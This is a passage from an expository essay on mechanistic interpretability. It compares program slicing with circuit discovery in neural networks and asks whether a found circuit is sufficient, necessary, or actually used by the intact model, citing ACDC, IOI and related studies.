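- It is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is gone.
- It is necessary if removing it from the full program or network changes the behaviour.
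- The full program or network actually uses it if it helps produce the output in an ordinary run.

The earlier examples have these properties in different combinations:

| Part | Sufficient | Necessary | Actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 of the program that sets x to 3 | yes | no | no |
| Lines 3 and 4 of the same program | yes | no | yes |
| The edge from a in max(a, b) | yes | no | yes |
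| The edge from a in min(a, b) | no | yes | yes |
| The main head, with a backup | yes | no | yes |
| The backup head | yes | no | no |

Weiser's definition requires only that a slice be sufficient. Every line of a smallest slice is necessary within the slice, but the full program may work without that line. A static slicer that traces dependences keeps everything the program might use, along with some statements it doesn't use. Korel and Laski's dynamic slices come closer to showing what a program used in one run, although they can miss a test that prevented a step from running. ORBS deletes code and checks only that the rest is sufficient on the tested inputs.

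A circuit's faithfulness measures how close it comes to being sufficient for the behaviour, given a particular choice of replacement values. Removing the whole circuit tests whether it is necessary. Neither test establishes that the intact model uses the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues provide some evidence that a search can find a circuit where there is no mechanism. They shuffled the weights of a trained model so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched the shuffled model for circuits that matched the original model's predictions. All the methods did much better on the trained model. But when the outputs of removed parts were replaced with zeros, two older pruning methods could still bring the shuffled model's predictions closer to the original's, which means they had partly constructed the behaviour by choosing what to remove.

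To learn what a model uses, researchers also need to examine ordinary runs. Conmy and colleagues describe a project by Mathwin and others on how GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with the right pronoun. The circuit that ACDC found carried information about the name through the position of the word "is". The researchers then ran the intact model and found that some heads in the circuit attended to the name and later ones to "is", as expected from the circuit. Attention alone doesn't prove that this information determined the pronoun, but they also tested the path by patching.

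### Whether different subgraphs carry one algorithm

A defender of circuit discovery can reply that different subgraphs may implement the same algorithm. Lines 1 and 2 of the four-line program are identical to lines 3 and 4, so two slices with no lines in common describe the same computation. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying words also differed in many edges but were largely interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, which overstates the problem for someone who only wants to know what the algorithm is.

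This reply doesn't work for every case. The XOR network passed the test for two different algorithms, so the disagreement there was not only about location. If the three-edge IOI circuit does favour the name with fewer mentions, it also seems to use a different algorithm from the published one. Sentences that mention both names twice could test this. A head that only counted mentions would favour neither name, but when Nainani and colleagues tried such sentences, the full model still favoured the right one by about 2.1.

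In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues show that the larger circuits use different edges and distribute them differently across the layers. It is still unknown whether these circuits also compute the answer in different ways.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the motion of objects with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers on familiar prompts could likewise accept any circuit that predicts them well. But correcting the model requires knowing which parts it uses, because editing an unused part may change nothing, just as changing line 1 of the program leaves x at 3.
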